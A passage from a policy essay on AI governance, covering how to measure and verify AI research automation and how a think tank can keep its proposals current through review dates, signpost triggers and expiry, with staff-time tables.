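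Developers can best measure automation because they have the records of how their researchers work. Sarma and colleagues consider outsiders' estimates far less reliable. But a developer may want investors to believe that AI is speeding up its research and regulators to believe that the speed-up is modest, so it has reasons to distort the figure in either direction. An outside evaluator with access to the records is more credible, but critics can dispute its findings if the company has redacted the evidence. The problem is worse for a treaty, since China would have little reason to accept an American evaluator's figure based on documents it cannot see.

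A law could reduce these disputes by fixing the measure and the baseline year in advance, giving a named agency access to the records, and setting a deadline for its finding. Because automation rises gradually, the law could also require a report whenever the share grows unusually fast, such as by ten percentage points in three months. It could also call for forecasts from developers, which would give officials some warning, since a measurement may arrive after the event. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for developers to estimate when their models might pass the highest tier of risk they have defined, as Zhang and colleagues note.

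### Three ways to keep a portfolio current

Officials can use triggers to decide when to adopt a proposal, but the organisation that wrote it also needs to know when to revise it. It can review its proposals on fixed dates or when a signpost changes, or let them expire unless somebody renews them.

Fixed review dates are simple, and they catch problems nobody thought to watch for. But they take staff time even when nothing has changed, and a proposal can go out of date just after a review. Suppose a think tank has twelve memos and two deep proposals. If each memo takes half a day to review and each deep proposal takes ten days, a full round takes 26 days. The table assumes that proposals go out of date at a constant rate, with the same 5.5-year median as the medical reviews, and that each review fixes everything.

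| Time between reviews | Staff days a year | Average share out of date, measured pace | Average share out of date, tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26 | 6% | 43% |
| 6 months | 52 | 3% | 26% |
| 3 months | 104 | 2% | 14% |
| 1 month | 312 | Under 1% | 5% |

At the measured pace, a yearly review is enough. At ten times that pace, the think tank would have to review everything about once a month to do as well, which would take more than one full-time employee. Following the early-2026 memo's advice to revise runbooks twice a year would leave about a quarter of them out of date at any given time.

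Reviewing a proposal when a signpost changes saves most of this work. Staff might reopen a licensing bill if a court limits the regulator's powers, or if a developer trains a leading model with much less computing power than the bill's threshold. But somebody has to watch the signposts, and staff will not notice when an assumption they never listed fails. Political signposts are especially easy to miss. Few drafters would have thought to watch for OpenAI's reversal on SB 53.

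Expiry dates remove proposals that nobody maintains. If nobody is willing to spend a day renewing a proposal, it probably has no supporter who would push for it in a crisis. But useful work can also disappear because people were busy, as happens with laws. A 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time. Renewal can also become routine. Congress set expiry dates for 16 of the surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act and made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

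| Method | Main cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review dates | Staff time when nothing has changed | Finding problems that nobody was watching for |
| Review on a signpost | Constant monitoring, and blindness to unlisted assumptions | Deep proposals with a few known weak points |
| Expiry unless renewed | Loss of useful work when people are busy | Large collections of cheap memos, and emergency powers |

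A think tank can combine triggers, review dates and expiry with a reasonable amount of staff time. Checking the load-bearing assumptions of each of the 14 proposals for an hour a month would take about 21 working days a year. Staff would then fully revise a proposal only if one of its assumptions had failed, and do one complete review a year to look for assumptions they had missed. Memos could expire after a year. A deep proposal's expiry date might fall in the middle of the crisis it was written for, so it could stay in force past that date while officials are considering using it.

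### When to drop a proposal

The history of SB 1047 suggests that a proposal can still be worth keeping after a number in it becomes outdated or it suffers a political defeat. The organisation should drop it if its problem has disappeared, if somebody has already enacted a better answer, or if an assumption it depends on has failed and repairing the text would take as much work as starting again. It should also drop a proposal that officials could no longer carry out in time. In the tenfold case, the inspection plan needs 15 months but gets only ten weeks of warning. Its supporters can push for the law and the inspectors now, or spend the money on something officials could still use.

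When staff drop a proposal, they stop updating it but keep the text. Keeping an old text takes almost no effort, as long as it carries the date of its last review and a note on why they abandoned it. Without the note, an official in a hurry might find the text and use it.
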